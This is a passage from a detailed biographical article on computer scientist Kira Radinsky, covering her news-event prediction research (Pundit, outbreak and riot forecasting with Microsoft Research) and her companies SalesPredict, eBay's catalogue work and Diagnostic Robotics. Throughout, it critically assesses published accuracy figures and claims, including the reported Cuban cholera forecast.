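# Kira Radinsky: a career in prediction research and business

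## Technion studies and the doctoral research on predicting news events

Kira Radinsky, born in Kyiv in 1986, is an Israeli computer scientist and entrepreneur. She works in predictive data mining, which finds patterns in large stores of past records and uses them to estimate what will happen next. She moved to Israel at four and began studying computer science at the Technion (the Israel Institute of Technology, in Haifa) at 15. Her doctoral thesis there was on forecasting events from news archives and other web data. In 2012 she co-founded SalesPredict, a company that forecast which customers would buy. Her work with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research on forecasting disease outbreaks and riots brought her wide press attention in 2013. eBay bought SalesPredict in 2016 and made Radinsky its chief scientist in Israel. She co-founded Diagnostic Robotics, which applies prediction to health care,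 in 2017, and the drug-delivery company Mana.bio in 2022. She also supervises research at the Technion.

### Degrees and dates

Radinsky started her studies at the Technion at 15 and finished her bachelor's degree in her twenties, though the Technion gives no exact year and profiles disagree about when she finished her degrees. The Technion's alumni page *Kira Radinsky* dates her time in its Excellence Program, a scholarship program, from October 2006 to April 2009 and mentions three years away as an army programmer. A Technion profile from her doctoral years puts the end of the bachelor's degree after her discharge from the intelligence corps, as does Hayadan's *Black belt, pink future*, a February 2013 article drawn from the same material. Some profiles give her the degree at 17, which would mean 2003 or 2004 and does not fit the Technion's account.

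Sources differ on whether Radinsky holds a separate master's degree. The Technion's 2013 announcement, *CS Graduate, Dr. Kira Radinsky, Has Made the List of 35 Top*, counts three degrees, but its alumni page lists only two, a bachelor's and a "direct" doctorate. According to Hayadan, the difference arises because she began a master's and then switched to the direct doctoral track.

Radinsky probably finished her doctoral thesis in 2012 and received the degree in March 2013. She presented the thesis at a faculty seminar on 9 October 2012 (Radinsky, 2012, *Learning to Predict the Future using Web Knowledge and Dynamics*). The National Library of Israel's record *Radinsky, Kira, 1986-* dates both the thesis and the degree to 2012, but Blum (2014), in *Bold scientist, successful CEO, brilliant black-belt*, an article on an Israeli government site, dates the award to March 2013.

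Her advisor throughout was Shaul Markovitch, a professor in the computer science faculty; the seminar notice lists Nir Ailon as a second advisor. According to the Technion, Markovitch later said that the thesis took on a problem that "seemed to be unsolvable with the tools currently available". Radinsky told The Jerusalem Post in 2013 that she chose the problem because she had been drawn to predicting the future from an early age and saw a great deal of unused data, and that she "never really stopped to think of how difficult the problem would be."

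### Tomorrow's news from today's searches

Forecasting systems can be judged by their precision, the share of their predictions that come true, and their recall, the share of actual events that they predicted. If a program issues 10 outbreak alerts, 6 of which come true, and 18 outbreaks occur in the same period, its precision is 60% (6 of 10) and its recall is 33% (6 of 18). A program that issues alerts only in obvious cases can have high precision and still miss most events. In 2013 the Technion credited Radinsky with a method that foresees events "with 80% accuracy", but the phrase doesn't make clear which measure the figure refers to.

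Radinsky began with *Predicting the News of Tomorrow Using Patterns in Web Search Queries* (2008), written with Davidovich and Markovitch, which used search histories from services such as Google Trends to predict which terms would feature prominently in future news. To judge whether a term would appear in tomorrow's news, their method checked whether the terms in today's searches had pointed to it in the past. They tested the method on news archives and found that it had predictive power.

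The same approach could forecast searches as well as news. Radinsky told the Technion that after a day of heavy searching about a fall in the dollar, the software predicted a rise in the popularity of "oil" and "shares". When Apple publicized a new product, it predicted a surge in searches about Apple stock. She granted that the Apple case had an obvious cause, and valued the statistical approach for finding links that nobody would have guessed. However, a method of this kind detects that one term tends to precede another without identifying the cause. It also predicts only single words, and "oil" in tomorrow's news might refer to a spill, a price or a war. On an older page also titled *Kira Radinsky*, the Technion calls this research the foundation of the thesis, but the thesis needed a way to predict whole events.

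### How Pundit works

Radinsky built a program called Pundit for this purpose. It takes a headline reporting an event and returns a short sentence naming another event that the first may cause. For example, given an earthquake in the Solomon Islands, it predicted a tsunami warning for the Pacific. Radinsky, Davidovich and Markovitch introduced Pundit in *Learning Causality for News Events Prediction* at a web research conference in Lyon in 2012, and described it in full that December in a journal article, *Learning to Predict from Textual Data*.

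The training material was about 14.4 million headlines from 1851 to 2009. Nearly all came from the New York Times, with about 146,000 from the BBC and WikiNews combined. (In the same announcement, Technion cited 500 years of literature, far more than Pundit used.) The program extracted cause-effect pairs, which are two events that a headline links with "because", "because of", "due to", "as", "after", "cause" or "lead to". Hand-written conditions removed false matches. They kept a headline about complaints of fraud surfacing after an Afghan vote but excluded one about a politician returning "after 10 years in Lansing", since a number following "after" usually marks a stretch of time. The resulting network had more than 7 million cause-effect links.

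Pundit stores each event by role: the action, the actor, the object acted upon, the instrument, the location and the time. If the US Army destroys a warehouse in Iraq with explosives in October 2004, "destroy" is the action, the US Army the actor, the warehouse the object, and so on. In symbols, an event is

e = ⟨P, O₁, O₂, O₃, O₄, t⟩

where P is the action, O₁ to O₄ are the actor, object, instrument and location, and t is the time. The reason for this bookkeeping is that shared words mislead. "US Army bombs a warehouse in Iraq" has more words in common with "Iraq attacks US base" than with a report of US Marines attacking a terrorist base in Kabul. By role, the bombing and the Marines' attack are the closer pair, since in both an American force is the actor.

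Exact repeats of an event are rare, so a system that relied on them would seldom predict anything. Pundit instead replaces specific items with wider classes, so that rare events yield usable patterns. This requires an ontology, a structured store of facts about how things relate, such as the fact that Ankara is the capital of Turkey. Radinsky and colleagues built theirs from Wikipedia, WordNet and other public sources, with about a billion labelled links. Pundit treats two things as similar when the same chain of links leads from each to a third. Paris and London are both capitals of countries in Europe, so they generalize to "city in Europe". The program uses the shortest such chain, since a longer one would lead to "city on a continent", which is too broad to be useful. The chain's length serves as the distance between the two things. To compare two events, Pundit normally averages the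 distances between their actions, actors, objects and other parts, and a small average means that the events are alike. Actions have their own ontology, in which "hit" and "kick" fall under one class.

Pundit uses this distance to sort its examples. It joins the two closest cause-effect pairs into a cluster, then the next closest, and continues until all the pairs belong to a single tree, with broad classes near the root and narrow ones further out. A new event enters at the root and moves outward as long as the next cluster resembles it more closely than the current one. A bombing in Baghdad, for example, passes "bombing" and stops at "bombing in city".

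Pundit's last step is to adapt a past effect to the new event. If an earthquake in Haiti is matched to a cluster represented by "Earthquake hits Turkey", whose recorded effect is "Red Cross help sent to Ankara", copying that effect would send Haiti's aid to Ankara. To avoid this, Pundit searches the ontology during training for a path from something in the cause to something in the effect. It finds the link "capital of" between Turkey and Ankara, and stores a template in which an earthquake hits a country and Red Cross help goes to that country's capital. For Haiti, the template predicts Red Cross help for Port-au-Prince. Some paths are longer. From a report of an arrest in Brooklyn followed by an emergency declared by Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, Pundit learned the path "mayor of the city of which this is a borough". That rule produces no prediction for Baghdad, because the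 ontology has no borough link there.

Some of the output was absurd. Headlines about people arrested for killing led Pundit to predict, from a report that lightning had killed five people, that the lightning would be arrested. A last step filters such results by checking how often two concepts, or their wider classes, have appeared together in those roles in the New York Times:

score = log [ p(both in their roles) ÷ ( p(one in its role) × p(other in its role) ) ]

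Lightning and other natural phenomena do not appear as the object of an arrest, so a prediction that lightning will be arrested gets a low score and the filter removes it. A person labelled 200 predictions to test the filter. Of the predictions it removed, 70% were implausible (its precision), and it removed 90% of all the implausible ones (its recall).

The rule that moves aid from Ankara to Port-au-Prince is the most ingenious part of the design, but it contributes less to the predictions than the example suggests. Radinsky and colleagues report that Pundit used a rule of this kind in 31% of predictions, and that it worked in more than 90% of those. The rest of the time, Pundit repeated the effect in the old headline it had matched. Generalization seems to matter more. A person who compared Pundit's predictions with those of a simpler program, which only looked for the past headline with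 the most similar text, judged Pundit's more plausible in 83% of cases.

### The test against people

For the main test, Radinsky and colleagues used Wikinews headlines from 2010, a year outside the training data. They drew 1,500 at random, asked a person to mark those reporting an event that could cause others, and drew 50 from the marked ones. Pundit gave its top-ranked prediction for each headline, and people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave their own. These workers could consult anything online and took a little over four minutes per headline on average. Ten other workers then graded both predictions for plausibility, from 0 to 4. A separate check of the news, up to a year after each event, showed whether the predictions had come true.

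Pundit's predictions averaged 3.08 for plausibility and the people's averaged 2.86. Of Pundit's predictions, 63% appeared in later news, compared with 42% of the people's. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The 63% is a precision figure in the sense defined earlier. The paper also calls the 3.08 a "predictive precision", though it is an average of ratings. The team did not measure recall, which would have required running Pundit on every headline from a given day and checking all the resulting predictions by hand. They left that for later work.

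The gap between 63% and 42% is somewhat suspect because Pundit and the human forecasters did not always make equally risky predictions. After Iceland's president vetoed a repayment of bank losses, the human forecaster expected banks in Reykjavik to report record withdrawals, while Pundit made the much safer prediction that there would be an official reaction. After Britain banned an Islamist group, the human predicted that the group would adopt another name, and Pundit predicted that it would grow. A specific forecast has more ways to be wrong. The researchers foresaw part of this problem and gave the example of predicting that the sun will rise. This was one reason they also graded plausibility, although bland predictions tend to score well on that too.

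In this field, it is generally hard to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Zhao (2020) points out in *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era*, a survey of the methods, that a predicted event seldom agrees with a real one in every respect, so researchers need some criterion for a match. Pundit's predictions had no dates, and a year left plenty of time to find a matching story, which probably raised the scores of both sides.

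The sample had only 50 events, so chance alone could move each percentage by about 13 points either way. The graders agreed only modestly. Their kappa was 0.3, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The team had not defined "plausible" for the graders, which may partly explain the modest agreement, and they note that similar language tasks usually reach a kappa of only 0.1 to 0.2.

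The human competitors were not strong either. Workers only had to pass a test to keep out bots and be in the United States, and nothing suggests that they had any forecasting experience. Radinsky and colleagues wrote that they expected experts to do better than Pundit, and that they were not claiming it was generally superior to people. They had written of "human-level performance" in the conference abstract, but in the journal abstract they changed this to performance equal to that of "non-expert humans", which is what the test supports. Comparisons with strong human forecasters came much later. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 AI models had likely matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, on a test called ForecastBench.

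The training data pose a deeper problem. Pundit's only evidence of causation is the wording of headlines, and "after" and "as" mark sequence at least as often as cause. Paid raters gave a sample of 500 extracted pairs an average of 3.11 out of 4 for causal plausibility, but one pair they rated very highly was that police pull over a car and two officers are shot. The traffic stop was the occasion for the shooting, but few people would call it the cause. This may not matter much for prediction, since a reliable sequence is useful whatever explains it, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to prevent the second event by stopping the first. Each rule was also based on an average of only three past examples.

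Pundit also could not estimate how likely its predictions were, because it learned only from headlines in which one event led to another. The training pairs did not include earthquakes that prompted no aid or bombings that led to no riot, so the program could not work out how often an effect fails to follow. It could still rank possible consequences by how well they matched past events.

The thesis covered news archives, changes in web content and changes in people's behaviour online. Its stated goal was to give the likelihood of future outcomes early enough for someone to act on the forecast. Radinsky told The Jerusalem Post that the work was less about predicting the future than about analysing the "probabilities of future outcomes based on what we have seen". Her work with Horvitz estimated such probabilities for outbreaks, deaths and riots.

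## Forecasting outbreaks, deaths and riots with Microsoft Research

Radinsky met Eric Horvitz, then co-director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, while interning there during her doctorate. Horvitz suggested that they work together on mining data, according to ISRAEL21c's *The Israeli who can predict the future*, a March 2013 interview. The internship lasted three months, according to a magazine citation in Technion's *MIT top 35 Innovator*, but American Technion Society's *Dr. Radinsky Predicts the Unpredictable* (2020) lists her as working at Microsoft from 2009 to 2012. Both could be right if the collaboration continued after she returned to Israel.

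Some of her other work with Microsoft was about the web. In *Predicting content change on the web*, Radinsky and Bennett (2013) studied how to forecast changes to web pages, which helps a search engine decide which pages to revisit. In a 2013 interview with Hollander, *Can Technology Predict The Future?*, she said she had also worked with Bing, Microsoft's search engine, on predicting how the aims behind people's searches change.

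Radinsky and Horvitz (2013), in *Mining the Web to Predict Future Events*, asked a different question from the one behind Pundit. Pundit names an event that a headline may cause. The new system starts with a kind of event that someone wants warning of, such as a cholera outbreak, and estimates how likely it is to follow today's news:

P(target event at time t + Δ | event at time t)

where t is the time of the report and Δ is the delay. Pundit could not produce such estimates, but Radinsky and Horvitz used whole news stories, so they could also count the floods that no outbreak followed.

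They concentrated on deaths, disease outbreaks and riots, where a warning might give someone time to intervene. Cholera is the clearest case because, according to the paper, it kills more than 50% of patients without treatment but less than 1% with prompt rehydration. Even a week's notice could therefore save many lives.

### From news stories to probabilities

The program sorted the New York Times archive for 1986 to 2007 into storylines, time-ordered chains of articles about one developing story. One storyline, for example, covers the arrest of Carlos the Jackal, the confirmation of his identity and his transfer to prison. The program looked for causes only within a storyline, so it did not have to compare every event in the archive with every other.

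To build storylines, the program compares the wording of articles, giving most weight to words that are frequent in one article but rare in the archive. It considers the 50 closest matches for each article, usually from within 14 days. On a collection that people had already sorted by story, this method found 80% of the articles that belonged together (recall), but only 34% of the articles it grouped did belong (precision). Radinsky and Horvitz therefore made the program leave out any article that would add too many new people, places and organizations to a storyline. This raised precision to 70% but lowered recall to 63%.

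The program then describes each event by the words in the article and by facts about the places and things it mentions, taken from more than 90 web sources. For the headline "Angola: Cholera Cases Rise Sharply After Floods", the facts include Angola's GDP, its population and how much of its area is water. For each word or fact, the program counts how often the target event came later in the same storyline, and it multiplies the results:

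P(target | event) ∝ P(target | f₁) × P(target | f₂) × … × P(target | fₙ)

where f₁ to fₙ are the words and facts, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The multiplication treats each word or fact as independent of the rest, which Radinsky and Horvitz call a naive assumption. "Storm" and "flood" often appear together, so a report with both counts much the same evidence twice, and the estimate can come out too extreme.

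Even 22 years of news contain few examples of any particular disaster. "Rwanda cholera outbreak" appeared 33 times, and the Comoros, an island country off the African coast, never appeared. The program therefore generalizes, as Pundit did, replacing Rwanda with "country in Africa". Often it also has to broaden the event it predicts. An event somewhere in Africa is weak evidence of coming deaths in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, so the program estimates the chance of deaths in the capital of the country where the event happened. It keeps a broader category only if doing so improves predictions on the training data.

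The resulting probabilities vary widely by place. Cholera follows 1% of floods overall, but 14% in countries where water covers more than 5% of the area, and 16% if the population density is also above 100. The figure is 33% for Lima and 67% for Rwanda. The paper doesn't give the number of floods behind these last two figures, but they match one in three and two in three, so they may reflect only a handful of cases. The probabilities also come from news reports rather than a record of all floods. An American newspaper is more likely to cover a Rwandan flood that has become a disaster, and those floods are presumably the most likely to bring cholera.

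The facts about places also help the program tell one drought from another. When New York City declared a drought emergency in March 1989, the program predicted no disease, and the only consequence was limits on water use, which ended in May. The program estimated that droughts lead to cholera mainly in dense populations near water in poor countries.

### Results on ten years of news

Radinsky and Horvitz tested the system on storylines from 1998 to 2007 that they had excluded from its training. They gave it only the first article of each storyline, which could not already mention the type of event being predicted. The system predicted the event if it calculated a probability above 50%. A separate test covered every headline from 2006 and 2007.

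They compared the full system with two simpler methods. The frequency method uses only how often an event appears in the archive. The co-occurrence method uses how often the wording of two events appears together, regardless of which came first.

| Method | Deaths: precision / recall | Disease outbreaks: precision / recall | Riots: precision / recall | General news: precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
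| Full system | 83% / 81% | 61% / 33% | 91% / 51% | 24% / 100% |
| Frequency | 59% / under 1% | 13% / 3% | 50% / 1% | under 1% / 100% |
| Co-occurrence | 46% / 61% | 40% / under 1% | 61% / 14% | 7% / 100% |

The full system did better than the simpler methods almost everywhere, but its value as a warning system depends heavily on the type of event. Its riot predictions were usually right, though it missed about half of all riots. For disease outbreaks, roughly four in ten alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the outbreaks. Its 100% recall on general news is not an achievement, because the frequency method also reached it and about three-quarters of the system's predictions in that category were wrong.

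Compared with using words from the news alone, the added facts and the generalization raised precision for disease outbreaks from 44% to 61%, with almost no change in recall. For deaths, they raised recall from 59% to 81%.

Radinsky and Horvitz also had the system predict whether an event would kill fewer than ten people, tens or hundreds. It chose the right range in 81% of cases. It was least accurate for the deadliest events, underestimating the toll in about 44% of those that killed hundreds.

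The median warning time was 8 days for deaths, 12 for disease outbreaks, 18 for riots and 9 for general news. The average for disease outbreaks was far higher, at 273 days, so some alerts came a year or more ahead. Such early alerts are hard to act on. They are also hard to credit to the system, because an outbreak within a year or two is likely anyway in a country with frequent cholera.

Precision would probably be lower in daily use. Radinsky and Horvitz appear to have drawn their test cases for deaths, diseases and riots from storylines that later mentioned one of these. Most newspaper stories never lead to a riot, so a system that monitored all of them would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

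The category of riots was also broad. One of the paper's examples concerns Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man whom New York police officers shot dead in 1999. The "riot" that the system predicted was a march after the officers' acquittal, at which protesters taunted the police. The forecast was based partly on an earlier "riot", a march by 250 people in the rain over a similar verdict in 1992. Few people would have been surprised by either protest.

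The paper's main cholera example has problems too. A drought report in February 2006 triggered an alert for Angola, and storms in January 2007 triggered another. Four days later, the New York Times reported that cholera cases there had risen sharply. But the drought article quoted in the paper is about eastern Africa, and Angola is on the Atlantic coast. A sharp rise in cases also suggests that cholera was already in Angola.

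### The "70 to 90 percent" figure

Press accounts usually reduced these results to a single figure. MIT Technology Review's *Software Predicts Tomorrow’s News by Analyzing Today’s and Yesterday’s* (2013) reported that the system's warnings were correct 70 to 90 percent of the time, and ISRAEL21c repeated the figure, calling it an "accuracy rate".

The number comes from the paper's introduction, which gives a precision of 70% to 90% and a recall of 30% to 60%. Neither range matches the paper's table, where precision for disease outbreaks is 61% and recall for deaths is 81%. The press accounts also left out recall, so readers could not know how many events the system missed. Radinsky gave both ranges when she spoke to Hollander. The "80% accuracy" in the Technion's 2013 announcement may also come from the paper's precision figures, since another Technion page calls it "an average precision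 of 80 percent", and the figures for deaths, outbreaks and riots average 78%.

Radinsky also told Hollander that her approach "significantly outperforms humans", but no people made forecasts for the 2013 paper. Radinsky and Horvitz used the co-occurrence method as a stand-in for human judgement, because it approximates whether people would agree that one text implies another. Radinsky's comparison with real people was in her work on Pundit.

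### The claim about cholera in Cuba

In 2012 Cuba had its first cholera outbreak in more than a century, and several accounts credit Radinsky's software with predicting it. This is her most famous forecast, but it is not in the paper. In *Meet the women lighting the Independence Day torches*, a profile in The Jerusalem Post, Zieve describes it as the most meaningful thing Radinsky had predicted.

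Radinsky told the American Technion Society in 2020 that in April 2011 the system identified an article about a drought in Cuba. The drought alone was not significant, but "a year and a half later" the system detected tropical storms. She said she alerted relief organizations and that cholera arrived soon after.

These dates don't match the outbreak's timeline. A year and a half after April 2011 is October 2012, but Cuba's health ministry had announced the outbreak on 3 July 2012. The Pan American Health Organization's *Epidemiological Alert* (2012) reported that the ministry had found 53 cases and three deaths by then. *Cholera in Cuba (Update)* (2012), a British travel-health notice from fitfortravel, reported that by 30 August the government had declared the outbreak over after 417 cases.

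The date of October 2012 is consistent with Hurricane Sandy, which was named on 22 October and then passed over eastern Cuba, as Neria and Shultz (2012) describe. The Times of Israel's *Israeli ‘web prophet’ maps the past to predict the future* links Sandy to the Cuban account and attributes the whole account to Radinsky's paper with Horvitz, which never mentions Cuba.

Radinsky may have misremembered the interval. According to Cuba Solidarity Campaign's *Cuba brings cholera outbreak under control* (2012), heavy rain in June 2012 flooded wells and latrines in Manzanillo, the city where the outbreak began. That was about 14 months after the drought article, so the sequence of drought, flood and cholera would hold, but the second alert would have come only weeks before the outbreak. According to the 2013 magazine citation, the software predicted the outbreak "months earlier". That would be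 true only of the drought alert, which Radinsky herself did not regard as enough.

None of the published accounts includes a forecast dated before July 2012. The data in the paper end in 2007. Radinsky did not mention Cuba in the abstract for her thesis seminar, held three months after the outbreak began, and the MIT Technology Review article of February 2013 covers only Angola. The following month, ISRAEL21c reported that the software had achieved "the same success" for Cuba as for Angola. The Angolan forecast was a test on historical data, so the Cuban one may have been too. ISRAEL21c added that the New York Times had not reported the events leading up to the Cuban outbreak, and that the software drew on countries with similar statistics instead. Radinsky may well have warned relief groups privately, but she does not name them in her account.

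Drought and rain also cannot explain how cholera reached Cuba, because floods spread the disease only where the bacterium is already present. Neighbouring Haiti was in the middle of an epidemic. PAHO counted more than 577,000 cases there by July 2012, and about 25,000 suspected cases in the Dominican Republic. Anyone following the region had reason to worry about Cuba regardless of the weather.

The biological evidence is consistent with spread from Haiti but does not prove it. The Cuban bacteria belonged to serogroup O1 and serotype Ogawa, according to PAHO's alert of 31 July 2012. *Reemergence of Cholera in Haiti*, a genetic analysis of a later Haitian outbreak, reports the same type for the strain that United Nations forces accidentally brought to Haiti in 2010. Many strains share that type, so tracing the Cuban outbreak to Haiti would require comparing genomes from both countries. At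 the end of August 2012, fitfortravel still described the route into Cuba as unknown.

The American Technion Society's article supports the Cuban story with a reversed statistic. It credits Radinsky with discovering that droughts followed by storms "occurred in 84% of cholera cases". In the paper's storylines, reports of cholera followed 16 of 19 significant droughts in Bangladesh between 1960 and 1991, or 84% of the droughts. The share of cholera outbreaks that followed a drought could be very different. If Bangladesh had 100 outbreaks in those years and 16 of them followed droughts, that share would be 16%.

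Even the correct version is weak evidence that drought matters. According to the paper, Bangladesh had about 50,000 cholera cases in an ordinary year of the late 1980s, so a report of cholera would eventually follow almost any event. Radinsky and Horvitz do not give a rate for periods without drought, which readers would need for comparison.

### 35 Innovators Under 35

After its February report, MIT Technology Review named Radinsky to its 2013 list of 35 Innovators Under 35, chosen from hundreds of candidates. The citation, as the Technion reproduced it, opens with Cuba and credits her software with finding that in poor countries, floods about a year after a drought often led to cholera. It describes the software's predictions as "about as accurate as those made by humans" and also mentions SalesPredict. The citation mixes two projects. Pundit used 150 years of news and had its predictions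 compared with people's, while the cholera pattern came from the work with Horvitz, which used 22 years of news.

Horvitz told MIT Technology Review that the results were good enough to suggest a more refined version could help aid agencies plan their responses. Microsoft had no plans to sell the system. Christopher Ahlberg, head of Recorded Future, a company that already sold forecasts based on online text, called it "good work" but said that turning it into a product would take further development. ISRAEL21c reported that Johns Hopkins University was looking into using the software to forecast where developing countries would most need scarce medicines.

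Radinsky later worked with the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation to look for patterns that preceded Ebola outbreaks. According to the American Technion Society, she found a chain of events that began with mining for gold and diamonds, which destroyed forests and drove bats towards towns.

### How language models forecast events

Language models can now make forecasts without storylines or hand-written rules. A model can take a question in ordinary words, such as whether a government will fall by June, and search the web for evidence. It uses the results to choose its next search and gives an answer after several rounds.

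A persistent difficulty is that a model with a search engine can look up how a past event turned out. In *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this using questions that had resolved between June 2025 and March 2026 on Manifold, a public forecasting site. They had the model Kimi-K2.5 answer the questions, then checked 200 of its search records. Only 7% were free of information from after the cut-off date. When they blocked pages published later than three days before each question resolved, that share rose to 88.5%, and the model's accuracy fell by roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the type of question. The drop suggests that some of the model's earlier success had come from finding the answer.

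Cai and colleagues then trained smaller models on each set of records. Those trained on the restricted searches made better forecasts. Kimi-K2.5 had searched across a wider span of dates when it could not access later pages, and the smaller models learned to do the same.

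## SalesPredict, eBay and Diagnostic Robotics

Radinsky turned from news to business before she finished her doctorate. In 2012 she and Yaron Zakai-Or, who had managed products at Microsoft and other technology firms, founded SalesPredict, an Israeli company that forecast which potential customers would buy. Zakai-Or was chief executive and Radinsky was chief technology officer. FinSMEs (2013), a business news site, dates the founding to May 2012, and eBay (2016) also gives 2012 in the announcement of its purchase of SalesPredict. Blum, however, puts the founding in March 2013.

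### How SalesPredict ranked customers

The idea came from Zakai-Or's time as a product marketing manager, when he spent a year travelling with a sales team. He told Startup Beat in *SalesPredict's predictive lead generation platform* (2014) that sales and marketing staff had spent half their time on bad meetings. When he described the problem to Radinsky, she said it was a perfect fit for what she wanted to do. They talked to potential customers, ran a couple of pilots and then signed their first client, MarketStar.

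SalesPredict's clients, mainly American technology firms, sold to other businesses. Its software combined a client's sales records with outside data to rank possible customers by their estimated chance of buying, a practice called lead scoring. It also identified existing customers who might buy more or might not renew. Clients paid a recurring fee based on the number of records they wanted processed.

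Sales records suit this kind of prediction better than the headlines used to train Pundit, because the records include leads that didn't become sales. A program can compare those leads with the ones that did to estimate the probability of a sale. The forecast is also easy to check, because the customer either buys or doesn't.

Blum describes SalesPredict as a way to commercialize Radinsky's academic research. The company used only the general approach from that research. Blum explains that it used different algorithms because the Technion owned the intellectual property in her work with Microsoft.

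An example with invented numbers shows what lead scoring can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 leads, of whom 50 will buy, and the 200 leads that the software ranks highest include 30 of those buyers. The precision of the top group is 15% (30 of 200) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). A salesperson who called 200 leads at random would reach about 10 buyers, so the ranking triples the number of sales per call. But a company that calls only the top 200 loses the other 20 sales. The ranking is therefore most useful when the staff don't have time to call everyone.

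According to Blum, SalesPredict claimed by early 2014 to increase conversions (leads that turn into sales) by 25% and to filter out 50% of bad leads. CTech's December 2022 profile, *Being an entrepreneur is like jumping off a cliff*, reports that clients almost tripled their conversion rates. A higher conversion rate can come with fewer sales, however. In the invented example, ignoring the bottom 800 leads triples the rate from 5% to 15% but reduces total sales from 50 to 30. Filtering out half the bad leads is not impressive by itself either, because discarding half of all leads at random would do the same. Neither article gives clients' sales before and after using the software, or the share of good leads it rejected.

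A good test would have split a client's leads at random between salespeople who saw the scores and salespeople who did not, then compared their sales. Without one, the best evidence for the product is that people paid for it. The company raised $1 million in August 2013, in a round led by the venture capital firms Pitango, AfterDox and RSL. It raised another $4.1 million in May 2014 from investors including Yandex, the Russian search company. Globes' *Saas co SalesPredict raises $4.1m* (2014) gives the total as $5.3 million, while Startup Beat gives $5.1 million. These investments show that investors expected the company to grow, but they are weak evidence of the scores' accuracy.

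### Product data and prices at eBay

eBay announced on 11 July 2016 that it would buy SalesPredict, without disclosing the price. Globes' *eBay acquires Israeli co SalesPredict* (2016) cites unnamed sources for an estimate of about $40 million, while SiliconANGLE's *eBay boosts predictive analytics powers with SalesPredict acquisition* (2016) cites media reports of $20 million to $30 million. Radinsky became director of data science and chief scientist for eBay in Israel, and Zakai-Or became a director of product management. They worked from eBay's development centre in Netanya.

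eBay wanted SalesPredict's staff mainly for a problem with its own catalogue. The site had more than 900 million listings, and much of the information in them was free text. To take an invented case, one seller might offer an "iPhone 6 64GB grey, small scratch" and another an "Apple phone, space gray, 64 gig". A person can see that these are probably the same model, but software has to extract the brand, model, storage, colour and condition before it can compare the two. eBay called this its structured data effort. It had bought Expertmaker, a Swedish machine-learning company, for the same purpose two months earlier.

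Once listings are in a common form, a program can learn how each attribute affects the price. Amit Menipaz, the eBay vice president in charge of structured data, said that the company would build models of the probability of selling a given product at a given price over time:

P(item sells by time t | product, price)

SalesPredict had tried to predict which customers would buy. At eBay, the aim was to predict how likely an item was to sell at each price, so that sellers could weigh a quick sale against a higher price. Buyers would learn which features made similar items cheaper or more expensive.

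In her XPRIZE biography, *Kira Radinsky, PHD*, Radinsky described her work at eBay as structuring billions of product texts into "the world's largest catalog" and predicting the economic interactions of millions of users. The CTech profile credits her with starting eBay's research group, which had almost 70 people in Israel, Germany and the United States. eBay's announcement only sets out plans, and neither later account reports how well the models predicted prices or whether sellers earned more by using them.

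Radinsky left eBay in October 2019 after three years. She announced on Facebook that she was joining Diagnostic Robotics as chief technology officer and chairwoman (Pick, 2019, *eBay's Chief Scientist in Israel Kira Radinsky Steps Down*). She had co-founded the company two years earlier, while at eBay.

### Diagnostic Robotics in the emergency room

Radinsky told CTech that she had always wanted to do something in health care but knew nothing about it. She said she began to learn the language of the field by working with Professor Varda Shalev. In 2017 she founded Diagnostic Robotics with Yonatan Amir, its first chief executive, and Moshe Shoham, who had founded Mazor Robotics, a maker of guidance systems for spine surgery.

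The company's first product was for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In *Emergency Room Robotics Startup Raises $24 Million*, Ravet (2019) described it as robots that assess people waiting for a doctor. By 2020, it used a questionnaire, which patients could also fill in at home. According to HIT Consultant (2020), the system used the answers to give medical staff the patient's own account of the problem, a list of possible diagnoses and a score for the risk of hospitalization. The staff still made the decision. The company had trained the system on millions of electronic health records from the United States and Israel.

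Asked in 2019 for measurements of performance, Radinsky said that the system's support for diagnostic decisions had "an 86% AUC", as reported in Globes' *Digital health co Diagnostic Robotics raises $24m* (2019). AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alerts against false ones, measures how well a system ranks people:

AUC = P(a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it)

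A system that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. AUC is not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct. Radinsky called the result satisfactory and said clinical trials were under way to support it.

In 2020 the company announced partnerships with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, on triage and with Brown University on behavioural health care, according to headlines collected on CTech's *Diagnostic Robotics* page. It also worked with Israel's Ministry of Health during the Covid-19 pandemic. The company tried forecasting where the disease would spread, which seemed to suit Radinsky's earlier research. But she later told Globes, in *Diagnostic Robotics raises $45m*, that there had been "no great need for forecasting", because Covid was everywhere and anyone could see the trends in the case numbers.

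### Predicting who can be helped

By 2022 the company had moved most of its American business out of hospitals. Radinsky told CTech that 70% of people in American emergency rooms should not have been there, though the profile gives no source for the figure. Her team concluded that the real problem was in primary care and began looking for patients whose health was worsening before they reached a hospital. Clients in Israel and South Africa still mostly wanted the hospital products.

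The new customers were mainly health insurers, which pay when their members go to hospital. The software reads a patient's file and, in some programs, the patient's answers to the company's periodic questionnaires. Diagnostic Robotics (2022) said the training data included tens of billions of "claims data points" and nearly 100 million patient visits. Radinsky told CTech it was 60 billion claims, but she may have meant data points, since a single claim contains many.

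The leading product in 2022 was for congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the body. Simple drugs can often prevent a crisis if someone notices the decline in time. Other companies were developing wearable or implanted sensors to detect it, but Radinsky said that few patients took up the wearable ones. Diagnostic Robotics instead sent questionnaires or had a nurse ask about symptoms, and its only device was a digital scale. (Sudden weight gain is a common sign of fluid building up.)

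For endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, the software searches medical files for women who may have it, then sends them questionnaires to find out whether their symptoms follow a monthly cycle. According to Radinsky, diagnosis takes three to eight years, and the company aimed to shorten that significantly. The company had products for about 25 diseases, five of which had completed what Globes calls "the entire process of validation".

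A nurse, like a salesperson, can call only so many people, so these products face much the same problem as lead scoring. But the patients most likely to go to hospital are not necessarily the best ones to call. "We aren't looking for the sickest patients," Radinsky told Globes. She wanted those "in the middle", who live their lives without noticing that they are getting worse. In principle, the quantity to predict is the benefit of calling:

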